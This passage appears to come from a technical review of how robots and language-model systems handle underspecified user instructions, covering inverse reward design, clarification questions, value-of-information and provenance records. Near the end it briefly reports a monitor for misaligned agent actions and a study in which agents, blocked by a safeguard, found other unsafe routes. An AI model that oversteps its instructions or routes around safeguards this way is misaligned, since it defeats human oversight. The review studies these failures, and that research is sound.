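A robot can also use this kind of uncertainty without asking questions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what they want in others.

In their example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered, and takes the reward literally, it will drive straight through the lava.

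Let *w* be a possible set of true weights on the features of a path, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote and *M̃* the environment she had in mind. The probability that *w* is what she wanted is

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(*β* *w*ᵀ*φ̃*) / *Z̃*(*w*)

Here *φ̃* is the average feature count of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M̃*, and *β* sets how good a reward designer Alice is assumed to be. The exponential is large if that behaviour would score well under *w*. *Z̃*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so *w* isn't favoured just for scoring all behaviour highly.

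Alice's environment has no lava, so the lava count in *φ̃* is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z̃*. If the prior treats the weights as independent, her reward leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged, even if she gave lava a weight of zero.

To act cautiously under this uncertainty, the robot samples several sets of weights and picks the path with the best worst-case score. In the mug example, suppose an engineer wrote reward A with an empty desk in mind, and the sampled weights for passing near a laptop are −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The straight path then scores −1.5, −1.0 or −0.5, and the detour scores −1.17 each time. The straight path has the better average (−1.0), but the detour has the better worst case, so the robot avoids the laptop even though nobody has mentioned one.

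It would avoid a paper napkin for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids new things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected it would be better to use the robot's uncertainty to prompt follow-up questions to the designer. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every score for a feature leaves ordinary planning unchanged but can change which path has the best worst case. Typical behaviour in the training environment was the best reference point in their tests, but it is one more default the designer has to choose.

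In simulation, the method avoided lava far better than literal optimisation did. This held even when the robot had no lava label and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier must give lava one of those labels, so the reward's input no longer shows that the square is new.

The formula is also hard to apply to rewards written by a language model. It requires *M̃*, but a model that writes a reward from one sentence doesn't normally record which situations it took into account.

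### Choosing what to show the designer

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses software to search for failures in simple driving tasks, where a designer would normally wait for them to turn up. The software keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and searches a large set of environments for the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The designer writes a reward that works in that environment, the software updates the distribution, and the search repeats. In the mug example, the software would propose the crowded desk rather than the empty one.

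He and Dragan tested this with simulated designers and robotics experts on a car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than it did with other ways of choosing environments. However, the search can only propose environments from the set it is given. If none of the simulated desks has a laptop on it, the search won't show any difference between the two rewards.

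People also seem to find it easier to judge one situation at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and software combined these into a distribution over possible rewards. Across two kinds of task, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. In tests that varied the difficulty and number of environments, it took 25.7% less time, and the resulting behaviour's shortfall from the best possible reward was 43.6% smaller.

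### Combining a demonstration with a sentence

Few users will write a reward function, but many can guide a robot's arm through a task. A single demonstration fits many reward functions. If a user guides the arm in a curve round a laptop and towards themselves, they may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to them, or move in curves.

*Masked IRL* uses language to rule some of these out. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.) Its robot describes each moment by 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the laptop and the human. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of the numbers matter. During training, the software adds noise to each of the others and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

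penalty = Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) · |*r*(*s* with number *j* changed) − *r*(*s*)|

where *m*ⱼ is 1 if number *j* matters. The model thus learns to ignore the gripper's distance from the human unless the instruction concerns it.

An earlier method that used language without such masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked poorly with GPT-4o's masks, because a single mistake permanently removed information. Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. On preferences held back from training, the paths chosen with GPT-4o's masks lost 44.8% less reward than those chosen with the earlier method.

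The results for ambiguous instructions are less reassuring. The researchers left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table") and had GPT-5 infer the full command from the demonstration. Its answers included the right command 76.4% of the time. GPT-5 could return several candidates but returned 1.12 on average, so it usually passed a single reading to the reward model. The reward model then trained on that reading as if the user had said it, even when it was wrong.

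The masks can also remove a condition that the user takes for granted. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop, so the reward is trained to ignore the tilt of the mug. That is right in the experiment, where the simulated user's preferences cover only what the instruction mentions, but in an office the robot could spill the coffee.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

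Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such conditions in the demonstrations. Suppose someone shows the robot how to carry coffee and always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from the laptop varies from 10 to 50 cm. Either the person doesn't care about the distance, or they do but were too busy keeping the cup upright to control it.

In the model, feature *i* affects a demonstration only through the product *β*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ, where *θ*ᵢ is how much the person values the feature and *β*ᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. If *β*ᵢ is zero, every value of *θ*ᵢ explains the demonstrations equally well. Analysing them therefore cannot distinguish indifference from inattention, and the robot has to ask the person.

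The method chooses what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and comparing this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who do or don't care about that feature. It then states its uncertainty in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations with that in mind.

This test could miss two kinds of gap. If the laptop stood in the same far corner during every demonstration, its distance might hardly vary, and the test would then class that distance as something the person had attended to. The test could also miss private preferences, because GPT-5.2 first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary and is instructed to leave out any feature whose relevance is unclear.

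Twelve people tried the method on a real Franka arm carrying a mug. They gave extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after receiving a sentence that named the uncertain feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 with the sentence, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot.

The differences are statistically significant but small, and much of the benefit came from how the software used the demonstrations. Once it had named a feature, it could weight people's demonstrations on the assumption that they had attended to that feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The sentence also always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the question, not whether the robot could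 find the gap.

More demonstrations are a lot to ask of someone who has already struggled to show everything at once, so in a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replace them with choices between two paths. They keep what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discard what the demonstrations suggested about the uncertain ones, and assume that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then picks the pair of paths for which the person's choice should reduce its uncertainty most. If nearly all the uncertainty concerns distance to the laptop, for example, the two paths differ mainly in that distance.

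In simulation, this approach beat standard preference learning by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. Another twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Discarding the misleading evidence and naming the uncertain feature each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. As before, the researchers supplied the correct list of uncertain features.

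Directing attention to one feature can make it harder to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise it, and the simulations showed a similar problem. When only one feature was uncertain, rewards learned from guided answers improved at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about that balance.

For safety, the participants compared simulated paths. A real robot could run arbitrary paths only behind a safety filter, so people would see only acceptable behaviour and never get to reject the paths the filter blocked.

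### Whether people notice errors

In these methods, the user answers questions about a difference that software has already found. A system can also show the user what it is about to do and rely on them to object. One way to do this is back-translation, which turns the formal objective back into plain language. LIMP shows the back-translation to the user, while ClarifySTL uses back-translation to compare candidate formulas with one another.

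There is little good evidence that people catch mistakes in such descriptions. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of signal temporal logic rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag and asked them to judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%. The English text gave no significant advantage over the formulas. Participants tended to approve the rule sets, and when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. People were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

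The text was a literal rendering of the symbols, and a fluent summary might be easier to follow. But working out everything a rule permits is probably harder than reading it. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trained in temporal logic translated formulas into English fairly well. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that if users misunderstand a property they have written, the tool applies it anyway. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

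With a simulated preview, people don't have to work out the consequences themselves, at least for the scene it shows, but they can still misread it. In the first study by Merker and colleagues, participants who watched the robot's current behaviour often picked the wrong feature to correct, although they had heard all four objectives beforehand, including keeping away from the laptop, and had just watched the robot neglect one. Five of the twelve still preferred this condition, as many as preferred the spoken explanation. Some found it easier to adjust a path they could see.

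*Distill* has users inspect a plan. They type a request and list the steps, and the software strikes out any step the robot could work out for itself. Users can restore those steps or remove others. They then mark which steps have to come first and whether each remaining action matters in itself or only for its outcome.

The method works well for removing detail that users never cared about. The researchers recruited 61 people online and gave about half of them two fixed goals: to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor. The average length of the lists that achieved both goals fell from 9.5 steps to 3.9. When the researchers moved objects around the simulated hospital, the robot needed 17.8 steps with the final specifications and 25.1 with the original lists.

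The users' review did not recover missing goals. After the automatic filtering, 21 of 28 lists achieved both goals, and the number was still 21 after the review. The other seven people had received both goals in writing, yet reviewed their own plans without fixing the omission. In the later stages, users answer questions only about steps already on the list, and some participants had trouble going back to an earlier stage.

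Among participants who chose their own task, 40% restored at least one step that the software had struck out. These tasks had no reference answer, so it is unknown how many of the restored steps were needed. Two participants wanted a simulator, one of them "to see what the robot would actually do".

### Features that no candidate contains

All the comparisons depend on the list of features. Rewards A and B differ over the laptop, but neither has a term for the tilt of the mug. Each reward therefore gives equal scores to two paths that differ only in tilt, on any desk. An answer about those paths would leave the odds unchanged, so software that selects informative questions would not ask about them. Generating ten more rewards doesn't help if they all leave out tilt.

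The missing feature can also make the answers to other questions misleading. Suppose the detour in the preview tips the mug and the straight path keeps it level. A user who chooses the straight path to save the coffee will seem not to care about the laptop, and the system will shift its odds towards A.

Inverse reward design has the same limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their robot avoided unlabelled lava because the raw numbers for lava differed from those for grass and dirt. The robot's data therefore has to change when a feature changes, even if the feature has no name.

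One remedy is to let users add features in their own words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a person watches a simulated path and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o checks whether the existing features can explain the correction. If they can't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it. It may then widen "laptop" to "electronics" and drop features it classifies as irrelevant.

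On a grid-world test that called for all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features. Twelve people then used it to make series of five corrections and rated it above two alternatives for understanding what they meant. But they saw the robot's path next to the ideal one, which a user at home would not have, so they only had to describe a visible difference.

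The preview must also be able to show the problem. If the simulator doesn't model the coffee, the user sees a quick delivery and doesn't notice anything to correct.

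## Which layer should ask the user

A gap can appear in the wording, in a comparison of rewards or in a simulated preview. Some part of the system then has to decide whether to ask the user about it. Four parts could do this: the language model that interprets the instruction, the translator that writes the formal objective, the planner or optimiser, and a run-time monitor that checks sensor readings and commands while the robot moves. One language model often does the first two jobs, but filling in a formal template can expose gaps that interpreting the instruction does not.

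A useful question requires evidence of a gap in the instruction, an estimate of the consequences of a wrong guess, wording that the user understands, and enough time to act on the answer.

| Layer | Evidence of a gap | Cost of a wrong guess | Wording | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The user's own words, but often no sign of a missing constraint | General knowledge only | Plain language | Nearly all |
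| Formal translator | Empty fields, and requests the formal language can't express | Little | Field names, which need rewording | Nearly all |
| Planner or optimiser | Conflicts between requirements, but not omissions | Calculated, within its model of the world | Facts and numbers | Usually enough before the robot moves |
| Run-time monitor | Sensor readings that no earlier layer had | Predicted for the next moments | Distances, forces and limits | Often less than a second |

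No layer meets all four conditions. The language model can ask "Which mug?" but hasn't calculated a path, so it can't determine whether the mug will pass over the laptop. The planner has the path, but it can't turn a smoothness weight of 0.053 into a question. A monitor that detects an obstacle 20 cm ahead of a robot moving at 1 m/s has a fifth of a second before a collision, which is too short for any user to answer.

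The best measurements of how quickly an answer loses its value come from tests on software agents. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. On one benchmark, when the missing piece was the goal, agents had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts if the answer came after 10% of the expected steps. The chance was 0.50 if it came after 30% and 0.39 after 70%, about the same as the 0.40 with no answer. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway through the expected steps. Some of these figures are based on only a few tasks.

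Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If *C*(*t*) is that share at time *t*, then

value of an answer at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

For the mug, this suggests that the robot should ask which one the user wants before it reaches, but can wait until it has lifted the mug to ask how to carry it.

The models in the study did not time their questions well. When they were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both models are now old.

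### What later layers cannot recover

There is also an information argument for asking early. Suppose two users say "Bring me the mug", one wanting the full mug and the other the empty one, and the language model writes `mug_2` both times. The planner receives the same input twice, so no amount of calculation will get each user the right mug. In the notation used earlier, where *u* is the instruction, *c* its context, *r\** what the user wants and *r̂* the objective passed on, this is a case of the *data processing inequality*:

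I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≤ I(*r\**; *u*, *c*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Translation can preserve or lose information about what the user wants, but it can't add any, even with a better planner.

The lost information might have made it unnecessary to ask the user. If the language model assigns a 55% probability to `mug_2` and 45% to `mug_1`, a planner that received both possibilities might calculate that bringing both mugs takes little more effort than bringing one.

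In a robot with sensors, later layers can get new information, contrary to what the argument assumes. When the gripper lifts the mug, the robot can tell from the weight whether it is full. Some gaps don't exist until then, because "quickly" doesn't conflict with anything if the mug is empty.

But the weight doesn't show whether the user minds a spill. A monitor that has only the weight and the name `mug_2` has no basis for slowing the robot down, and a language model that never receives the weight has no basis for asking the user. So the layers have to pass the instruction down and the readings up. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a small example in which a user adjusts a robot's motion by mentioning an elbow. The language model has access to the planned motion, which shows which elbow is meant, so the user doesn't have to say left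 or right.

### When a question is worth its cost

A robot should ask when the answer is expected to avoid more loss than the question adds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the mug is full, a spill adds a loss of 50, and carrying the mug slowly adds a loss of 2. Asking adds a loss of *q* for the delay and the interruption, and the user answers correctly.

| Choice | If the mug is full (20%) | If it is empty (80%) | Expected cost |
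|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it fast | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Carry it slowly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then choose | 2 + *q* | *q* | 0.4 + *q* |

Asking the user is better than carrying the mug fast if the penalty for asking is less than 9.6. But the robot also has a cautious default, and asking is better than that only if the penalty is less than 1.6.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the mug is full, *L* the cost of a spill and *s* the cost of going slowly. The robot should ask if

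*q* < min(*p*(*L* − *s*), (1 − *p*)*s*)

The right-hand side is largest when *p* = *s*/*L*, which is 4% in this example. A question is then worth up to 1.92. At 50%, where the robot is most uncertain, a question is worth only 1, because going slowly is then clearly the better guess. A system that asks when it is most uncertain will therefore sometimes ask at the wrong time.

Several systems include part of this calculation. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies a high penalty to interrupting the person just after it has asked something, and lowers the penalty as time passes. It weighs this penalty against its uncertainty about the person's goal, but not against how bad a mistake would be. *MIGU* (2026) compares the value of acting on the most likely reading with the value of asking one yes-or-no question, but counts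 every wrong reading as equally bad. It first discards the least likely readings, keeping the smallest set that covers at least 90% of the probability. In the mug example, that step would remove a 4% chance of coffee, the case in which a question is most useful.

Wrong answers sharply reduce the value of asking. If the user is wrong one time in ten, the expected cost of asking rises from 0.4 + *q* to 1.52 + *q*, and asking is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.48. If more than one answer in seven is wrong, going slowly is better even when *q* is zero. This is a good reason to prefer questions that are easy to answer, as Terashima and colleagues do.

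Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same kind of rule to whole instructions. An operator sets the cost of each response to each kind of instruction:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability *p*, or unsafe. Executing it has a lower expected loss than asking when 20(1 − *p*) < *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the robot should execute it only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction is instead either clear or ambiguous, the threshold falls to 83%.

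Derner tested this with three small language models. On household instructions, the system's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, one of which was a prompt that told the model the costs. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. When it was moved unchanged to two new robot settings, its cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher.

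The probabilities matter as much as the penalties. When Derner estimated them only from a vote among ten repeated answers, two of six model set-ups never executed a clear instruction. These tests all involved decisions about written instructions, so they didn't cover gaps that appear while a robot is moving.

### Early questions, formal checks and cautious defaults

Fang and colleagues' system clarifies a sentence before translating it, and in the human evaluation it clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. At that stage, the question can use the user's own words, and no translation has to be undone. However, the system doesn't yet have the information to judge whether a gap matters. It may ask what speed "quickly" means when every permitted speed would be acceptable, and it has no reason to mention coffee that hasn't been detected.

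Others prefer to translate first and let formal tools find the problems, as Raman and Kress-Gazit did with their minimal explanations of conflicts. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results on a physical robot. The system uses a symbolic planner where it can and a language model where it can't, and checks the model's proposed actions against rules written in PDDL. On ten tasks with a four-legged robot, it succeeded every time, compared with 50% for a language model alone and 30% for a symbolic planner alone. But an engineer wrote the rules beforehand, and this kind of check can't reveal a missing rule.

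A third group keeps the objective uncertain and lets the robot ask questions while it acts. Merker and colleagues do this for demonstrations, which alone can't show whether a person was indifferent or inattentive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language. Its system, REVOIR, keeps several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than a system that always asked.

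Exact planning over everything a user might want is intractable, so REVOIR looks one step ahead and considers a small set of guesses, all written by a language model. If none of those guesses mentions the coffee, simulated answers won't reveal that the coffee matters. Language models also simulated the users in these tests.

The last option is to choose cautious defaults and ask rarely. In the mug example, this is the right policy whenever the penalty for asking a question is above 1.6. The worst-case planning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for inverse reward design is an example of a cautious default, although they expected follow-up questions to work better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide evidence for a different reason to ask rarely. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, under REVOIR, asking a question often had no benefit. That result comes from answering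 written questions, so it may not apply to a spill, which a user can't correct.

Caution also brings penalties that accumulate. A robot that always carries slowly incurs a penalty of 2 on every trip, including the 80% when the mug is empty. Sometimes no option is cautious in every respect, as when slow carrying protects a patient's drink but delays a medicine. Derner also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something over one that refuses.

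These approaches suit different gaps, so a designer can use more than one. An early question is best for the choice of mug, because nearly all the later work depends on that choice. For the coffee, a scale in the gripper is better than a question, because a robot that has weighed a full mug can slow down for a penalty of 2. Formal checks are best for conflicts that only a planner can find.

### Designs that keep the gap visible

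Combining the approaches requires an objective that can mark which values nobody has decided. Language to Rewards lacked this because its prompts often forced the model to supply a number. In *COCORELI* (Bhar, Naim and colleagues, 2025), every field of an action starts as `null`, and the system can't carry out the action until an instruction or an answer has filled each required field.

The COCORELI paper tests its system on a simulated construction task in which a misplaced part can't be moved. When the instructions about two parts were incomplete, a comparison system made of several language-model prompts detected the missing information 98.5% of the time but invented a location in 78.2% of cases. COCORELI detected the missing information 96.5% of the time and invented nothing.

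This shows that noticing a gap doesn't necessarily stop a system from filling it with a guess. It is weaker evidence that only a hard block works, because the systems used different language models, and a third system, which ran on GPT-4.1 and alternated reasoning with actions, invented details in at most 3% of cases without a hard block. Bhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only gaps that the form has a field for. For example, a form with fields for the object, its colour and its location would not prevent a robot from tipping the coffee out.

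A more detailed record also shows where each value came from. The system in *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record when setting up fluid simulations, labeling each decision as explicit, derived, default or unresolved. An unresolved decision that affects the result blocks the simulation until somebody clarifies it, and conflicting requirements send the work back to the planning stage.

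EasyFoam met all the acceptance criteria on 52 of 126 tasks, compared with 21 for the next best system. No experiment removed only the labels, so their contribution is unknown. The labels also missed an error in one task, where a stopping rule inherited from a tutorial ended the simulation after 145 steps instead of the 500 the user had asked for. The solver reported a normal finish, but a later check on the output found the problem.

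The robot planner in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* keeps a list of what it has confirmed, guessed and ruled out, and what remains uncertain. The uncertain items determine what the robot looks for next.

A monitor can use the same idea if it receives the user's request along with the proposed action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether each value in a software agent's action traces back to the request or to earlier results. It also checks whether the agent has picked one of several possible readings without justification, such as paying a bill when the user only said to "handle" it. On one benchmark, the monitor wrongly allowed 2.1% of the misaligned cases, compared with 44.3% for a language model that judged each action directly.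 On another, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. Tracing only works for values that the action contains, so it cannot detect a missing tilt limit.

Blocking an action without asking the user about it may not help much. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents in which a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. The agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating.

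### Questions that start in a lower layer

When a planner or monitor finds a problem, another component has to put it into words. This idea predates large language models. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) describes a tool that proposed extra assumptions when no controller could satisfy a specification, and let the user accept or reject each one. The paper left easy-to-understand explanations for future work.

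Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, went further and turned the assumptions into spoken questions:

1. The robot translates the instruction into temporal logic and tries to build a controller.
2. If it can't, it adds what its sensors currently show and tries again.
3. If that fails too, it finds the events that could defeat it, such as a block moving out of reach, and works out an assumption that would exclude them.
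4. It fills in a template using the user's own words for the object, as in "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
5. If the user says yes, it adds the assumption and tries to build the controller again.

They demonstrated this on a two-armed Baxter robot but didn't study how well people understood the questions. The translation model fully recovered only 42 of 60 instructions, even on its own training data, so some questions could have been about a task nobody had requested. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) uses a similar method to ask about the robot's map, for example whether two capsules are connected.

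Language models have made the wording easier. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a planner calculates which goals conflict and a language model explains the result in everyday terms, for example that the user can have any two of three conflicting goals. The prompt instructs the model to use only the planner's list and to leave the choice to the user. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a model scores the predicted outcomes of the robot's possible behaviours against the instruction and, if several fit, writes a question listing them.

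Sometimes a lower layer reports a failure to a higher one, which handles it without asking the user. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), when a motion fails, a vision-language model receives a sentence naming the action, the arm and the collision, and revises the planning problem itself. This makes sense for two colliding arms, about which the user has no preference, but the model could also drop something the user cared about in the same way.

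None of these robot systems combines labels for where each value came from, permission to leave a value open, and a route for questions from below. A combined design is therefore still a proposal. For "Bring me the mug from the desk, quickly", its record might look like this:

| Part of the objective | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | the user | stated |
| Object | `mug_2`, possibly `mug_1` | inferred |
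| Top speed | 0.8 m/s | inferred from "quickly" |
| Grip force | 10 newtons | default from the gripper's software |
| Tilt limit | none | not specified |

The language model would ask about the second row before the robot moved. If the gripper then found that the mug was full, the monitor would report the weight and the open tilt limit to the language model, which could add a limit or ask the user. This works only if someone has included a row for tilt.

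### Who answers for a default

The same record would show who chose each value, which anyone investigating an accident would need to know first. A number alone, such as a smoothness weight of 0.01, doesn't show who chose it.

The systems above assign the decisions to different people. Derner has the operator set the costs and so decide how many needless questions are worth one avoided accident. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* leaves the trade-off between goals to the user.

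Boteanu and colleagues' questions shift some of the burden to users, who might not notice. In one example, the robot asks whether the red cube will stay within reach and whether the user will remove the block on top of it. A user who says yes has agreed to do part of the job and supplied an assumption that the controller's guarantee depends on, perhaps thinking they were only answering a question. If the cube later moves out of reach, the guarantee no longer holds, and the record will show that the assumption came from the user.
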